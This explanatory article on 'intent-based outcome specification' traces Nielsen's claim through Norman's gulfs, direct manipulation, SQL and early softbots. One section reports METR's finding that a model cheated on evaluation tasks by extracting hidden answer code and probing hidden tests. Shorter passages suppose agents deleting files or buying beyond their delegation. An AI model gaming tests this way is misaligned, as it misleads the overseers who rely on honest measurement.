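# Intent-based outcome specification: telling a computer what you want instead of how to do it

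## Goals, commands and the two gulfs

In intent-based outcome specification, the user tells a computer what result they want, and the computer chooses the steps. The name comes from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, who claimed in 2023 that generative AI had introduced this as a new way of working with computers. In the older way, command-based interaction, the user gives one instruction at a time, sees the result and chooses the next. Both typed commands and graphical interfaces with menus and buttons are command-based.

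A generative model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce new text, images, computer code or other material. A prompt is the text or other material a user gives such a model to tell it what to produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. For example, a job seeker might prompt a model to draft a cover letter, then use an agent to send it to ten employers.

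A useful theory for comparing commands with stated outcomes dates from the mid-1980s, long before any of these systems. A group at the University of California, San Diego developed it while trying to explain why computers were so hard to use and why a few felt easy.

### Seven stages of action

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman belonged to that group. In *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) he divided the use of a machine into seven stages. Suppose a writer is working on a long document in an ordinary word processor, and one heading is hard to distinguish from the text around it.

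1. **Goal.** The writer wants the heading to stand out. A goal, in Norman's definition, is the state a person wishes to achieve.
2. **Intention.** The writer decides to make the heading bold. An intention is the decision to act so as to achieve the goal.
3. **Action specification.** The writer works out what to do in this particular program: select the words of the heading, then press the button marked B.
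4. **Execution.** The writer drags the mouse across the words and clicks. Everything before this happened in the writer's head.
5. **Perception.** The writer sees that some letters on the screen have become heavier.
6. **Interpretation.** The writer takes this to mean that the heading is now bold, and that the paragraph below it is not.
7. **Evaluation.** The writer judges whether the heading stands out. If it still doesn't, a new intention follows, perhaps larger type.

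Even in a task this small, the intention is only one of several that would serve the goal. Larger tasks require more than one intention. In Norman's example, a person prints a draft letter and thinks it doesn't look right. The intention "improve the appearance of the letter" gives little guidance on what to do, so the person decides to change indented paragraphs to block paragraphs. With the software of the time, that meant replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file, then formatting the file again to see the effect. Each of these intentions needs its own evaluation, because the person can replace every code correctly and still dislike the letter.

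Norman called this an approximate theory. He had counted four stages in earlier work, and he doubted that clearly separate stages exist. People skip stages, repeat them or take them out of order, and sometimes an alarm starts the sequence and the goal comes afterwards. All the stages are things the user does, so the model leaves out whatever the machine does between execution and perception. This hardly matters for a bold button, where that interval is too short to notice, but an agent may work through dozens of steps in it.

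### The two gulfs

People think of their goals in psychological terms, but machines work in physical ones. Norman illustrates the mismatch with a bath. The bather cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but the taps control the hot and cold flows separately. To make the water hotter without changing the total flow, the bather has to turn both taps at once, in opposite directions. If the hot and cold water come out of separate spouts, it is also hard to tell whether the mixture is right.

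Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) named the two difficulties in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*. The gulf of execution is the distance between a user's goal and the form in which the user must express it to the system. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and the user's judgement of whether the result meets the goal. A designer can narrow one gulf without narrowing the other. In plumbing, for example, the mixing spout made the result easier to judge, and the single-lever tap later made the wish easier to express by using one movement for flow and another for temperature.

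A badly designed device can leave both gulfs wide. Norman owned a refrigerator with one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food". The labels suggested that each control set the temperature of its own compartment, but the controls interacted. The instructions also called for a 24-hour wait after each adjustment so the temperatures could stabilize, which made it easy to forget what the adjustment had been. Norman suspected that the machine had a single thermostat and a single cooling unit, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air. An owner who knew that could have worked out what to turn. Norman calls this understanding a conceptual model, and compares it to scaffolding from which the user builds a bridge across the gulfs. People need the model when they are learning a system or looking for a fault, though experts can usually do without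 it.

Designers can bring the system closer to users by building controls and displays that fit how users think about the task, and users can move closer to the system by planning, translating and learning. The gap always has to be bridged, but how much each side contributes varies.

Researchers now apply the two gulfs to generative models. *Texterial* (2026), on writing with language models, places one difficulty in each gulf: users are unsure what the model can do, and unsure what to expect back from it. Its framework draws on the "gulf of envisioning", Subramonyam and colleagues' term for the distance between a first intention and a prompt that takes into account what the model can do and what it should produce. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026) adds a third gulf, abstraction, to the original diagram and moves into it the mental work of forming intentions and judging outcomes. The theory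 is not settled, but these revisions keep the distinction between telling the machine what you want and finding out what it did. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) criticizes the field for giving the gulf of evaluation far less attention than the gulf of execution, which prompt libraries, templates and similar aids all address.

### Semantic and articulatory distance

"Gulf" is a rather coarse term because it covers different problems. The program may have no command for what the user wants, or it may have one that requires a keystroke that is hard to guess. Hutchins and colleagues separate these cases by treating every interface as a language, in which even turning a steering wheel counts as an expression. Every expression has a meaning and a physical form.

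Semantic distance is the gap between the meanings an interface can express and what the user wants to say or to learn from the output. It depends on whether the user can say the thing at all, and whether they can say it concisely. Articulatory distance is the gap between the physical form of an input or output and its meaning. A button labeled with a bold B looks a little like its effect, so the articulatory distance is short. A control code typed before and after a heading may have the same effect, but its form doesn't indicate what it does.

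Both distances occur in both gulfs, and a different stage of action crosses each one.

| Gulf | Distance | Stage that crosses it | In the case of the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Semantic | Intention | From "it should stand out" to "bold", which the program offers |
| Execution | Articulatory | Action specification | From "bold" to selecting the words and pressing B |
| Evaluation | Articulatory | Interpretation | From heavier letters on the screen to "the heading is bold" |
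| Evaluation | Semantic | Evaluation | From "the heading is bold" to "it stands out" |

The two remaining stages after the goal, execution and perception, are where the user physically meets the machine.

On the execution side, semantic distance depends on how much of the translation the system does. The worst case is what the computer scientist Alan Perlis called the Turing tar-pit, where everything is possible but nothing interesting is easy. A user there could in principle do anything by shuffling individual bits, but would have to plan every shuffle. Higher-level languages shorten the distance by offering ready-made operations in the terms of the task. Hutchins and colleagues warn that the better a language fits one kind of task, the worse it tends to serve others, and that in the extreme case what the language covers is easy and everything else is impossible. Adding more specialized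 operations restores the range, but then users face a huge vocabulary and equally large manuals.

Their example for the evaluation side is a water tank. A user wants to control how fast the water level rises. After making an adjustment, the user looks at a meter that shows only the current level. Suppose it reads 40 centimetres, and two minutes later 46. The user has to remember the first reading, subtract it from the second and divide by the time to learn that the water is rising at 3 centimetres a minute. If that is too fast, the user makes another adjustment and repeats the whole procedure. The meter provides enough information to work out the rate, but doing so takes the user's attention and mental arithmetic.

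A second display shows the rate of change itself as a graphic, so the user can see it at a glance. The tank, the water and the control are the same as before, so the gulf of execution is unchanged. Only the semantic distance in the gulf of evaluation has shrunk. (The displays came from Steamer, a working system for teaching people how a ship's steam plant operates.) The rate display is better only for this goal, because semantic distance depends on the task as well as the interface. The meter would be better for someone who wants to stop filling at 60 centimetres.

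Two displays that carry the same information are equal in semantic distance but can differ in articulatory distance. A table of numbers and a moving graph can carry the same information about a changing quantity, but the graph is quicker to take in because its shape changes as the quantity changes.

### What practice changes

Experienced users often report that an awkward interface feels perfectly direct. Hutchins and colleagues describe an expert in vi, a text editor that works by terse typed commands. The expert claimed that they only had to think of deleting a word and their fingers would type "dw".

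They answer that an interface can feel direct either because its terms are close to the user's intentions or because the user has crossed the gulf so often that crossing it has become automatic. The expert once had to learn that "d" stands for deleting and "w" for a word, and in what order they go. After enough repetition, the expert remembers the whole command instead of planning it. The editor now feels direct because of the user's practice, but the distance between the intention and the letters "dw" is the same as on the first day, and a newcomer still has to cross all of it.

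This makes users' reports hard to interpret, since an expert's satisfaction may come from the interface or from years of habit. It also matters for design, because practice helps only with intentions that recur, while a change to the interface can help someone on the first attempt.

Users can also adapt more deeply, by coming to think about the task in the system's terms. This brings the two sides closer together but, according to the same paper, may prevent some intentions from ever arising. For example, a writer who has used one program for years may stop wanting any layout that the program cannot produce.

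### Worlds and conversations

In the 1980s the most admired way of narrowing both gulfs at once was direct manipulation, which means working on visible objects by quick, reversible actions whose effects show at once. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term. Shneiderman (1983), in *Direct Manipulation*, describes such systems by these properties:

- The object of interest stays continuously visible.
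- Physical actions or presses of labelled buttons replace complex syntax.
- Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object shows immediately.

Shneiderman adds a fourth principle, about letting beginners start with a small set of commands, but Hutchins and colleagues treat the first three as the definition. His favourite example is driving. To turn left, the driver rotates the wheel left, watches the view change and corrects. He asks the reader to imagine typing a command to turn left by 30 degrees, and then another to find out where the car is.

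He arrived at his list by talking to enthusiasts and examining the systems they liked, which is a sensible way to find a pattern but doesn't establish its cause. The evidence he cites is mixed. In one comparison, work took about half as long with editors that show a full page as with editors that show one line. But in several experiments, people who had a detailed flowchart of a program did no better at understanding or repairing it than people who had only the code. He also makes a claim that bears directly on delegation, that users gain confidence because they initiate each action, feel in control and can predict how the system will respond.

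Hutchins and colleagues thought that short distances alone could not explain this feeling, and they contrasted two kinds of interface. One is a conversation, in which the user and the system exchange descriptions of a world that the interface does not display, and the system acts as an intermediary between the user and that world. The other is a model world, in which the user acts on objects and sees them change.

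When a typed command returns a list of file names, changing a name on the screen does nothing to the file. If the list instead consists of objects that the user can open, move or throw away, the user can use the output of one action as the input to the next. In a conversation, people can refer back to what someone said, but they cannot manipulate it directly. On-screen objects need not be pictures, since the characters in a modern text editor behave as objects too.

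Distance and engagement (their word for the sense of acting on the things themselves) vary separately. A good high-level language can let users express something very close to what they intend while keeping the world hidden. A vivid model world can still require far too many small actions. A written prompt seems to belong with the high-level languages, because the user can describe the task in everyday terms and the work happens out of sight.

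The three also saw advantages in conversation, since descriptions can do some things that pointing cannot. Making one heading bold by hand is easy, but a person with two hundred headings wants to say "every heading", and direct manipulation has trouble distinguishing a single object from a whole class of them. It also handles variables, repetition and work that needs more precision than a hand can give poorly. They recommended scripts for repetitive operations and expected conventional programming languages to survive.

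Directness comes in degrees. Johnson and Roberts (1989) rank four ways of moving a circle on a screen in *Direct manipulation*, a sidebar to a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early graphical workstation. The most direct is to pull the circle with a finger. A mouse adds a layer of indirection, arrow keys add another, and a typed command is the least direct because only the syntax and meaning of the words determine what happens. They also note that direct manipulation encourages users to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant, an agent or a coworker. Johnson and Roberts were curious to see which view people would come to prefer as both kinds of interface improved.

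## What Nielsen claimed and how he qualified it

*AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023) appeared about six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Nielsen argues that people had previously worked with computers in only two basic ways, batch processing and command-based interaction. He considers generative AI a third paradigm because it lets users state the result they want without giving the steps, which reverses what he calls the "locus of control". He supports this with a brief history and one worked example, and reports no experiment of his own.

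Nielsen doesn't define "paradigm". Judging by the cases he groups together, he means the basic way a person and a computer divide up the work and take turns at it.

### Three paradigms

In batch processing, which Nielsen dates from about 1945, the user wrote out the whole job in advance, often as a deck of punched cards, and handed it to a data center. The center ran the job later, often overnight, and the user came back for a stack of printout. A small mistake could make the output meaningless or prevent any output, so getting a job right commonly took several days.

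Command-based interaction arrived around 1964 with time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. Working one command at a time helps even people who aren't sure what they want, because they can change course as results come in. This works well only if the system shows them what happened, and early systems often didn't. Unix, for example, gave feedback only when a command failed, so users had to work out what a successful command had changed.

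| | Batch processing | Command-based interaction | Intent-based outcome specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | Every step, in advance | One step at a time | The desired result |
| Who chooses the steps | The user | The user | The computer |
| When the user can correct course | After the whole job | After each command | After the result appears |

The move from batch processing to commands changed when users saw results, but users wrote the steps in both cases. Outcome specification changes who chooses the steps, and it can bring back some of the waiting of batch processing. In 2023 Nielsen doubted that "interaction" was the right word for it, because he saw no turn-taking or gradual progress. He has since revised that view, and in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (Nielsen, 2026) he calls the chat window the most rigidly turn-based design since the teletype.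 He also now compares agents that run for hours with batch processing, since their users may wait a long time before learning that the work went in the wrong direction.

Nielsen treats command lines, full-screen text terminals and graphical interfaces as three generations of one paradigm. A graphical interface changes how the user gives a command and usually shows the result much better, but the user still picks every step.

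Nielsen's older paper, *Noncommand User Interfaces* (1993), clarifies his reasoning with the example of deleting a file by dragging its icon to a trash can. The user wants to remove a document from the disk and has no particular interest in moving a small picture out of a window. The icon stands in for the document, so dragging it is a way of telling the computer to delete something, even though it looks like handling an object. Hutchins and colleagues had sharply distinguished describing a world to a computer from acting on objects in it. Nielsen groups the two together because the user decides each step in both.

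He counted more finely in the 1993 paper, where a table lists command languages, hierarchical menus and windows with icons as separate interface paradigms. On that count, generative AI would come well after third. The same paper says that all of these rest on commands, so he didn't contradict himself when he later merged them. Still, "first in 60 years" depends partly on how coarsely one counts paradigms, as well as on whether stating outcomes is new.

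The "locus of control" is, roughly, who or what decides what happens next. In command-based interaction, the computer does what the user tells it, even when the user has picked the wrong command. When the user states only an outcome, the computer decides how to proceed. Nielsen says this "completely reverses" the locus of control, which seems too strong even on his own account, because the user still sets the goal and judges the result. In Norman's terms, the computer takes over action specification and execution, along with many of the smaller intentions that lead to the goal.

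### The magazine cover

Nielsen's example is an illustration for a pulp science-fiction magazine. He asked Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's image generator, to draw a cowboy wearing a space suit on an airless planet with two red moons. A few seconds later, he had four pictures to choose from. He says an illustrator using the image editor Photoshop in 2021 would have built up such a picture through hundreds of commands.

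His one sentence didn't specify the cowboy's pose, the composition or any color except that of the moons, so the model filled these in. Most of the saving comes from this, since in Photoshop the illustrator has to settle each of those details by hand.

But Nielsen wasn't happy with the space suits. An illustrator who dislikes a sleeve in Photoshop usually knows how they drew it and can redo that part. Nielsen had only his sentence and four finished pictures. He thought another round with the AI might fix the suits, but found that the tools of the time supported this kind of gradual refinement poorly. The comparison therefore favors the image generator a little, because the hundreds of commands end in an illustration for a client, while the sentence produced four suggestions that Nielsen still wanted to change.

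This led him to warn more generally that users who don't know how the computer did something may find it harder to correct. The problem was serious because AI systems' results often contained errors. He accepted the appeal of a computer that does what people mean instead of what they say. The idea is old, and his 1993 paper describes a feature of the Interlisp programming system called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". If a user named a file that didn't exist, DWIM looked for a likely spelling mistake, corrected the name and reissued the command. A guess like that is much easier to check than the many guesses a model makes when it draws a whole picture.

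Nielsen also thought that the chatbots of 2023 had deep usability problems and would not resemble the interfaces of a few years later. He took the emergence of "prompt engineers", who specialize in wording requests to AI, as a sign that the tools were too hard to use. He compared prompt engineers to the trained searchers who queried medical and legal databases for other people until Google made it possible for anyone to search. He also worried that written prompts would exclude people who struggle to describe their needs in prose.

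Nielsen's most basic doubt was whether AI systems could reach high usability through outcome specification. He said this was unclear, and that he doubted it because he was a "GUI bigot" (a GUI is a graphical user interface). He considered clicking on things too intuitive and useful to give up. This is more a preference than an argument, as he concedes with the joke, but it means that the person who announced the paradigm did not expect it to work well alone.

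### What he predicted for graphical interfaces

In 2023 Nielsen expected command-based interaction to survive in a less dominant role. He thought future AI systems would probably combine commands with stated outcomes and keep many graphical elements. Some readers nonetheless take him to have predicted the end of graphical interfaces.

Murrell (2023), in *Are AI UIs Really Better?*, noticed Nielsen's reservations, understood him to be sticking with graphical interfaces, and agreed with him. Murrell also warned, as Nielsen had not, that developers who aren't open about how a system works can hide biases or deliberate misinformation in it, as well as honest mistakes.

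Almost two years later, Nielsen (2025) made a more drastic prediction in *Hello AI Agents*. He expected people to deal only with their own agent, which would visit websites and operate software for them. If no human ever looks at a website, nobody needs to design its appearance for humans. In what he called the ultimate scenario, the traditional user interface would disappear.

Nielsen still saw reason to keep websites for at least ten more years, when they would have to serve both people and agents, and he left open whether human visitors would ever disappear completely. There was little evidence of a change at that point. He cited a study of 3,000 websites in which agents accounted for about 0.2% of the average site's traffic, but noted that the true figure might be higher because some agents don't identify themselves. He also said he could find no real usability studies of people using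 general agents for real tasks.

He soon qualified the prediction further. In May 2025 he asked in *No More User Interface?* whether traditional interface design would die along with the interface, and answered "Not entirely". In August he pointed out in *UX Roundup* (Nielsen, 2025) that the agent itself will have an interface, though he thought only a handful of companies would need people to design one. By March 2026 he was saying that the graphical interface would lose its central place but not disappear, and that people would use the screen to inspect and correct work begun elsewhere.

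The 2025 prediction is also about the slightly different question of whether people or their agents will operate websites and applications. Someone could accept all of it and still expect people to review their agents' work by clicking on things.

### Noncommand interfaces

In 2023 Nielsen also distinguished outcome specification from the noncommand interfaces he had described thirty years earlier. With a noncommand interface, the computer responds as a side effect of something the user would have done anyway, so the user doesn't have to state any intent.

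He explains the difference with a car door. In an old car, the driver gives a command by turning a key in the lock. In a car with voice recognition, the driver might specify an outcome by saying they want the car unlocked. A third car has a noncommand interface and unlocks when the driver pulls the handle. The driver would pull the handle whether or not the door was locked, so they never have to ask for it to be unlocked.

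Nielsen's 1993 examples show how much depends on the user's attention. One was a video game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling off the screen. The player normally steers the paddle with a joystick, but in an experimental version an eye tracker placed it wherever the player looked. Nielsen found that he could watch the ball and the paddle would be there, so he stopped thinking about the paddle.

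He made a similar distinction in music. Some systems listened to a musician and played the rest of the orchestra's part to fit. The musician just played, so this was a noncommand interface. Another system followed the gestures of a person conducting it. Nielsen did not count that as truly noncommand because the conductor's attention is on telling the computer what to do, even though gestures are natural and a conductor's instructions are much broader than ordinary computer commands.

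By this test, a person writing a prompt is like the conductor because they know they are instructing the machine, even if they give a very broad instruction and leave the details to it. Nielsen made the same distinction in 2023, when he wrote that outcome specification fell short of a noncommand system.

In July 2026, Nielsen blurred the distinction he had drawn in 2023. He graded 23 of his predictions from the 1993 paper and a 1996 paper with Don Gentner, gave himself an average of 71%, and acknowledged the conflict of interest. He wrote that noncommand interfaces had "shipped in 2023" because generative models interpret what people ask for and fill in what they leave out. But the 1993 idea was that the computer would infer what users want and that users wouldn't have to ask. Current models infer a lot, but chatbot users still have to ask, so the 2023 distinction is more useful.

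Some newer systems do come closer to the older idea. In October 2026 Nielsen described "always-on" agents, which fill a role that the user gives them and start each task without waiting for a request.

### The 2026 restatement

Nielsen, in *Intent by Discovery*, restated the claim in March 2026. He kept the name and the three paradigms, but he now said that an intent is more than a wish in ordinary language. To be usable, it needs at least three parts:

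- **The outcome** is the result the user wants.
- **The constraints** set limits on acceptable behavior.
- **The delegation boundary** defines what the system may do on the user's behalf.

Nielsen's example is the request "Plan my Chicago trip". To act on it properly, the AI needs to know the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether it may buy tickets or only prepare options. Suppose a traveler wants to be in Chicago for a conference on Wednesday, for less than $900, without missing a call on Tuesday afternoon. The traveler lets the agent choose flights but not pay for them. Getting to the conference is the outcome, the price and the call are constraints, and the rule about paying is the delegation boundary. If the agent buys a suitable flight for $700, it achieves the outcome and respects both constraints but violates the delegation boundary.

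The restatement also changes the user's job from operator to supervisor. An operator plans the work and carries it out through commands, while a supervisor delegates and leaves much of the planning to the system. Nielsen takes this idea from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines and has looked at automation for decades. Supervisors make different mistakes from operators and need different safeguards. Shneiderman's favorite comparison for direct manipulation was driving a car, but Nielsen says the right comparison now is managing a chauffeur.

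The 2026 claim is in one respect weaker than the 2023 version, in which users said what they wanted and left the method to the computer. A budget can still count as part of the result, but a rule that the agent may prepare a booking but not pay for it is about the method. Users therefore have to say something about how the work is done, even if they no longer list the steps. They also keep more authority than they would under a complete reversal of control, since Nielsen now wants systems to show their plans and ask for consent before taking high-stakes actions.

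The later claim is much broader, though. In 2023 his main example was a picture, and he doubted that the approach could become highly usable. By 2026 he was writing about systems that buy tickets, send email and change shared documents, and he thought designers would have to change how they measure usability. If a user spends a minute on a request and the agent then works for hours, the time the user spends on the task is of little use as a measure. How quickly the user can check and correct the result matters more. Mistakes can also be more serious, because a user can try again after getting a picture of an ugly space suit but can't take back an email that the recipient has already read.

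Nielsen also gave up an assumption that the original name seems to require: that users have an outcome in mind and can specify it. He now advises designers not to assume that people know what they want, and to help them find out by giving them alternatives to react to. In May 2026, he wrote in *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping* that "a prompt is not intent", only a first rough attempt to express it. The full intent includes trade-offs the user hasn't mentioned, how much risk they will accept and which failures they would find intolerable. In June, he drew on Google DeepMind research about advanced users with complex problems and concluded in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* that such users discover their goals by experimenting.

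This brings back a strength he saw in the older, command-based interaction. In 2023 he wrote that it let people start without a fully specified goal and work it out from the results of their first commands. If people using AI also need to see results before they know what they want, they need to see some of them early, while changing course is still easy.

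## Whether "what" can be separated from "how", and whether doing so is new

Nielsen's distinction between "what" and "how" seems obvious, but in practice the same instruction can be either, depending on who is describing it.

A vi user who thinks "delete that word" types "dw". For the user, the outcome is a sentence without the word, and the two keystrokes are the means. For the programmer who wrote the editor, deleting a word is a procedure: find where the word starts and ends, remove those characters, close up the text and redraw the line. For someone who has to cut an essay to 800 words, deleting the word is one step toward a goal the editor has no command for.

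Hutchins and colleagues place descriptions of a task on a scale that runs from the user's intention, such as formatting a paper, down to operations on individual bits. An interface lets the user describe the task at some level on this scale, and the system carries out everything below that level. Every command therefore leaves some of the "how" to the computer. For example, a user who clicks a bold button doesn't specify which pixels to darken. Every outcome is also a means to a higher-level goal. Nielsen's space cowboy was an outcome for him, but a magazine publisher uses a cover to sell copies.

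The form of a request doesn't determine whether it specifies what the user wants or how to do it. A plain-English prompt can be a procedure, such as one telling a chatbot to read a report, list its main claims, compare each one with a table of figures and write a paragraph about those that don't match. Requests in some formal languages, on the other hand, contain hardly any steps.

### Queries and thermostats

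In SQL, the most widely used language for getting information out of databases, users mostly describe the results they want. Chamberlin and Boyce, at IBM, presented its first version in *SEQUEL* (1974). They saw it as part of a "gradual evolution" from procedural languages, where the user writes the steps, to declarative ones, where the user describes the problem. They wanted to make programming cheaper and to let accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners query databases themselves.

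Their examples come from a department store. To get the names of everyone in the toy department, the user gives the column they want, the table it is in and the condition a row must meet:

`SELECT NAME FROM EMP WHERE DEPT = 'TOY'`

A clerk with a printed table would go down the department column and copy out the name beside each "TOY". The query contains no such instructions. A database program can usually find the rows in several ways. According to *Planner/Optimizer*, a page in the manual for the database program PostgreSQL, each way produces the same results. PostgreSQL compares the alternatives, if there aren't too many to examine, and selects one.

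Even a query can be read as a procedure. Chamberlin and Boyce give two readings of the same expression, a request for the items sold by departments on the second floor. It can be read as steps, finding the departments on that floor and then looking up what they sell, or as a description of any item whose department is on that floor. They treat neither reading as the correct one.

They also had to settle questions that English leaves open. Suppose three people work in the shoe department, two earning $10,000 and one earning $16,000. The average salary is $12,000 if both of the equal salaries count, but $13,000 if the program removes duplicates first. By default, SEQUEL keeps duplicates for calculations such as averages and removes them otherwise, but the user can override either default. Similarly, a user who asks for employees earning more than the shoe department gets everyone who earns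 more than at least one person there, unless the user adds the word ALL.

A thermostat is a simpler case that doesn't need a computer. The resident sets a target of 20 degrees, and the thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer, so the resident never operates the boiler. But someone who wants to be comfortable without a large heating bill has already done some planning by choosing 20 degrees, so the target is itself a means.

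### What the user leaves open

If "what" and "how" depend on the level of description, it is more useful to ask what the user leaves open and how the system fills it in.

| What the user supplies | What they leave open | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "dw" in a text editor | Where the word ends, how the text closes up | Fixed rules that the manual describes |
| 20 degrees on a thermostat | When the heating runs | A fixed comparison with the room temperature |
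| A database query | The search plan, the treatment of duplicates | A choice among plans with the same results, and documented defaults |
| A sentence describing a space cowboy | The steps, the pose, the composition, most of the colors | Whatever the model learned in training |

Users of the editor, the thermostat and the database can find out in advance how the system will handle what they leave unspecified. Image models have regularities too, and experienced users learn some of them, but no manual lists them, and Nielsen got four different pictures from one prompt.

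The gaps also differ in what they affect. A database user can ignore the search plan because every valid plan returns the same rows, and a poor one only takes longer. But the cowboy's pose is part of the picture, so when Nielsen didn't mention it, he left open some of the "what" as well as the "how". The term "outcome specification" is slightly misleading here because the user usually specifies only a few features of the outcome, and the system supplies the others along with the steps.

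### Goals that include the method

Sometimes people care how a result comes about. Someone whose friend has lost a parent could ask a model for a condolence letter and get one that is kind, accurate and better written than their own would be. But the friend values such a letter partly because somebody sat down and thought about them. The same words would probably mean more if the sender had struggled for an hour to write them.

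A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War wants the student to do the reading and work out an argument. The teacher needs the essay only as evidence that the student did this. A student who hands in an essay written by an AI model hasn't done that work.

A buyer usually doesn't mind how an agent makes a purchase, as long as it stays within certain limits. Someone who asks for the cheapest train ticket doesn't want the agent to claim a student discount they aren't entitled to, even if the ticket gets them to the right city.

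A defender of the distinction could say that these users described the outcome badly. If they had asked for "a letter that I wrote" or "a ticket bought honestly", the method would have been part of the "what". This is a fair reply, and Nielsen's later definition of intent allows for it by including constraints and a delegation boundary. But nobody can tell by looking at a ticket whether it was bought honestly, so the user would need a record of how the agent got it and could no longer ignore the steps.

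Apart from effort and honesty, the method can also matter because it limits what a person can produce. Hutchins and colleagues compare a piano with a violin. To play middle C, a pianist presses one key, while a violinist has to put a finger in exactly the right place and draw the bow. The piano is more direct for producing the note, but the violin may be more direct for playing a piece well, because the player can add vibrato and make slight changes in pitch. The piano saves the player work by fixing how the string sounds, which also prevents the player from varying the sound in those ways.

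### One model, three scores

METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, reported in June 2026 that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether scoring took the model's method into account (METR, 2026).

The score was a 50% time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records their times. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. That chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which it reaches 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the model takes. Models are typically several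 times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic agent software.

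METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated what would happen if it left them out or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

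The way cheating is counted can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a task that takes people 20 hours. Two succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and one fails. The success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure (METR's usual method), 67% if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 83% if cheating counts as success. Judging from this task alone, the horizon would be below 20 hours with the first method and above 20 hours with the other two.

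METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The huge gap between the figures is therefore partly due to a shortage of long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It also thought the wording of the prompts and instructions could affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR wrote that this review did not change its conclusions.

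Sol's rank against other models also depends on how cheating is counted. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR couldn't tell from the final output alone whether an attempt at these tasks should count, even though the tasks should be unusually easy to judge by outcome. METR designs them to be self-contained and precisely specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Software flagged suspicious runs, and human reviewers then examined what the model had done.

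Better tests would deal with some of the cheating by rejecting programs that pass only because the model found out what the tests contain. Such programs may not be the working programs that METR wanted. But when a model copies the right answer from a file it wasn't supposed to read, a stricter check of the answer wouldn't help, because the answer is still right and METR wanted to know whether the model could work it out.

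### Was it the first new paradigm in 60 years?

The claim that Nielsen makes in his headline rests on three premises, the last of which he leaves implicit:

- Before 2023, users specified the steps, either all at once or one at a time.
- With generative AI, they specify the result.
- No earlier system let them do this.

The second premise is roughly right, except that users specify only part of the result. SQL counts against the other two. By the mid-1970s, people could describe the rows they wanted and leave the search to the computer, and Chamberlin and Boyce already saw this as part of a wider trend. Nielsen's own comparison with Google also counts against those premises, since people searching the web describe what they are looking for without telling the search engine how to find it.

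He could reply that a query is just a powerful command, since the user enters it, looks at the rows that come back and enters another. But people use chatbots the same way, so by that reasoning a prompt is also a command, and there is no third paradigm.

A query also does only one kind of thing. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a closer precedent for a system that plans a whole job. Its softbot, short for "software robot", used a Unix command line and the early web to carry out requests. Under its first design principle, the person indicates what they want and the softbot decides how and when to do it, which is almost the same as Nielsen's definition.

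In one example, the user wants to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The user fills in a form, and the softbot turns it into a logical formula requiring that every file that is a memo, has "budget" as its subject and doesn't contain the word "draft" reach a particular person. To identify that person, the softbot runs a command that lists every Mitchell at CMU, even if it already has a record of one, because there may be others. If there are several, it prompts the user to choose. If the user left out the workplace, the softbot asks for more detail, because searching for every Mitchell on the internet would be impractical.

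Next, the softbot plans the delivery. To send an email, it needs an address, and the program that looks up addresses requires the person's city or institution. If the softbot has neither, it can search a bibliographic database for a technical report that shows where the person works. When one method fails, it goes back and tries another.

Etzioni and Weld also expected users to leave things out and make mistakes, so they treated a request as a clue to the goal. Nielsen came to a similar view of prompts in 2026. Etzioni and Weld also saw the danger in letting the computer choose the steps. A softbot asked to bring disk use below 90% could delete irreplaceable files. The planner guarantees that its plan will reach the stated goal, but not that the user will accept the side effects. They proposed that a softbot should use resources sparingly, clean up after itself and refuse to make destructive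 changes, though they had not yet built these safeguards. By 1997, researchers were publicly debating whether users should want such agents.

### Domains that someone had to model

The best reply on Nielsen's behalf is that all these systems worked only where someone had modelled the domain in advance. A query about the toy department works because somebody gave the table a column for departments. The softbot's programmers had to describe by hand what had to be true before each command it could use and what would be true after it, and they had to write another description for each new internet service. Most people are uncomfortable with logical notation, so users chose from a menu of request forms, but they couldn't make requests in free text.

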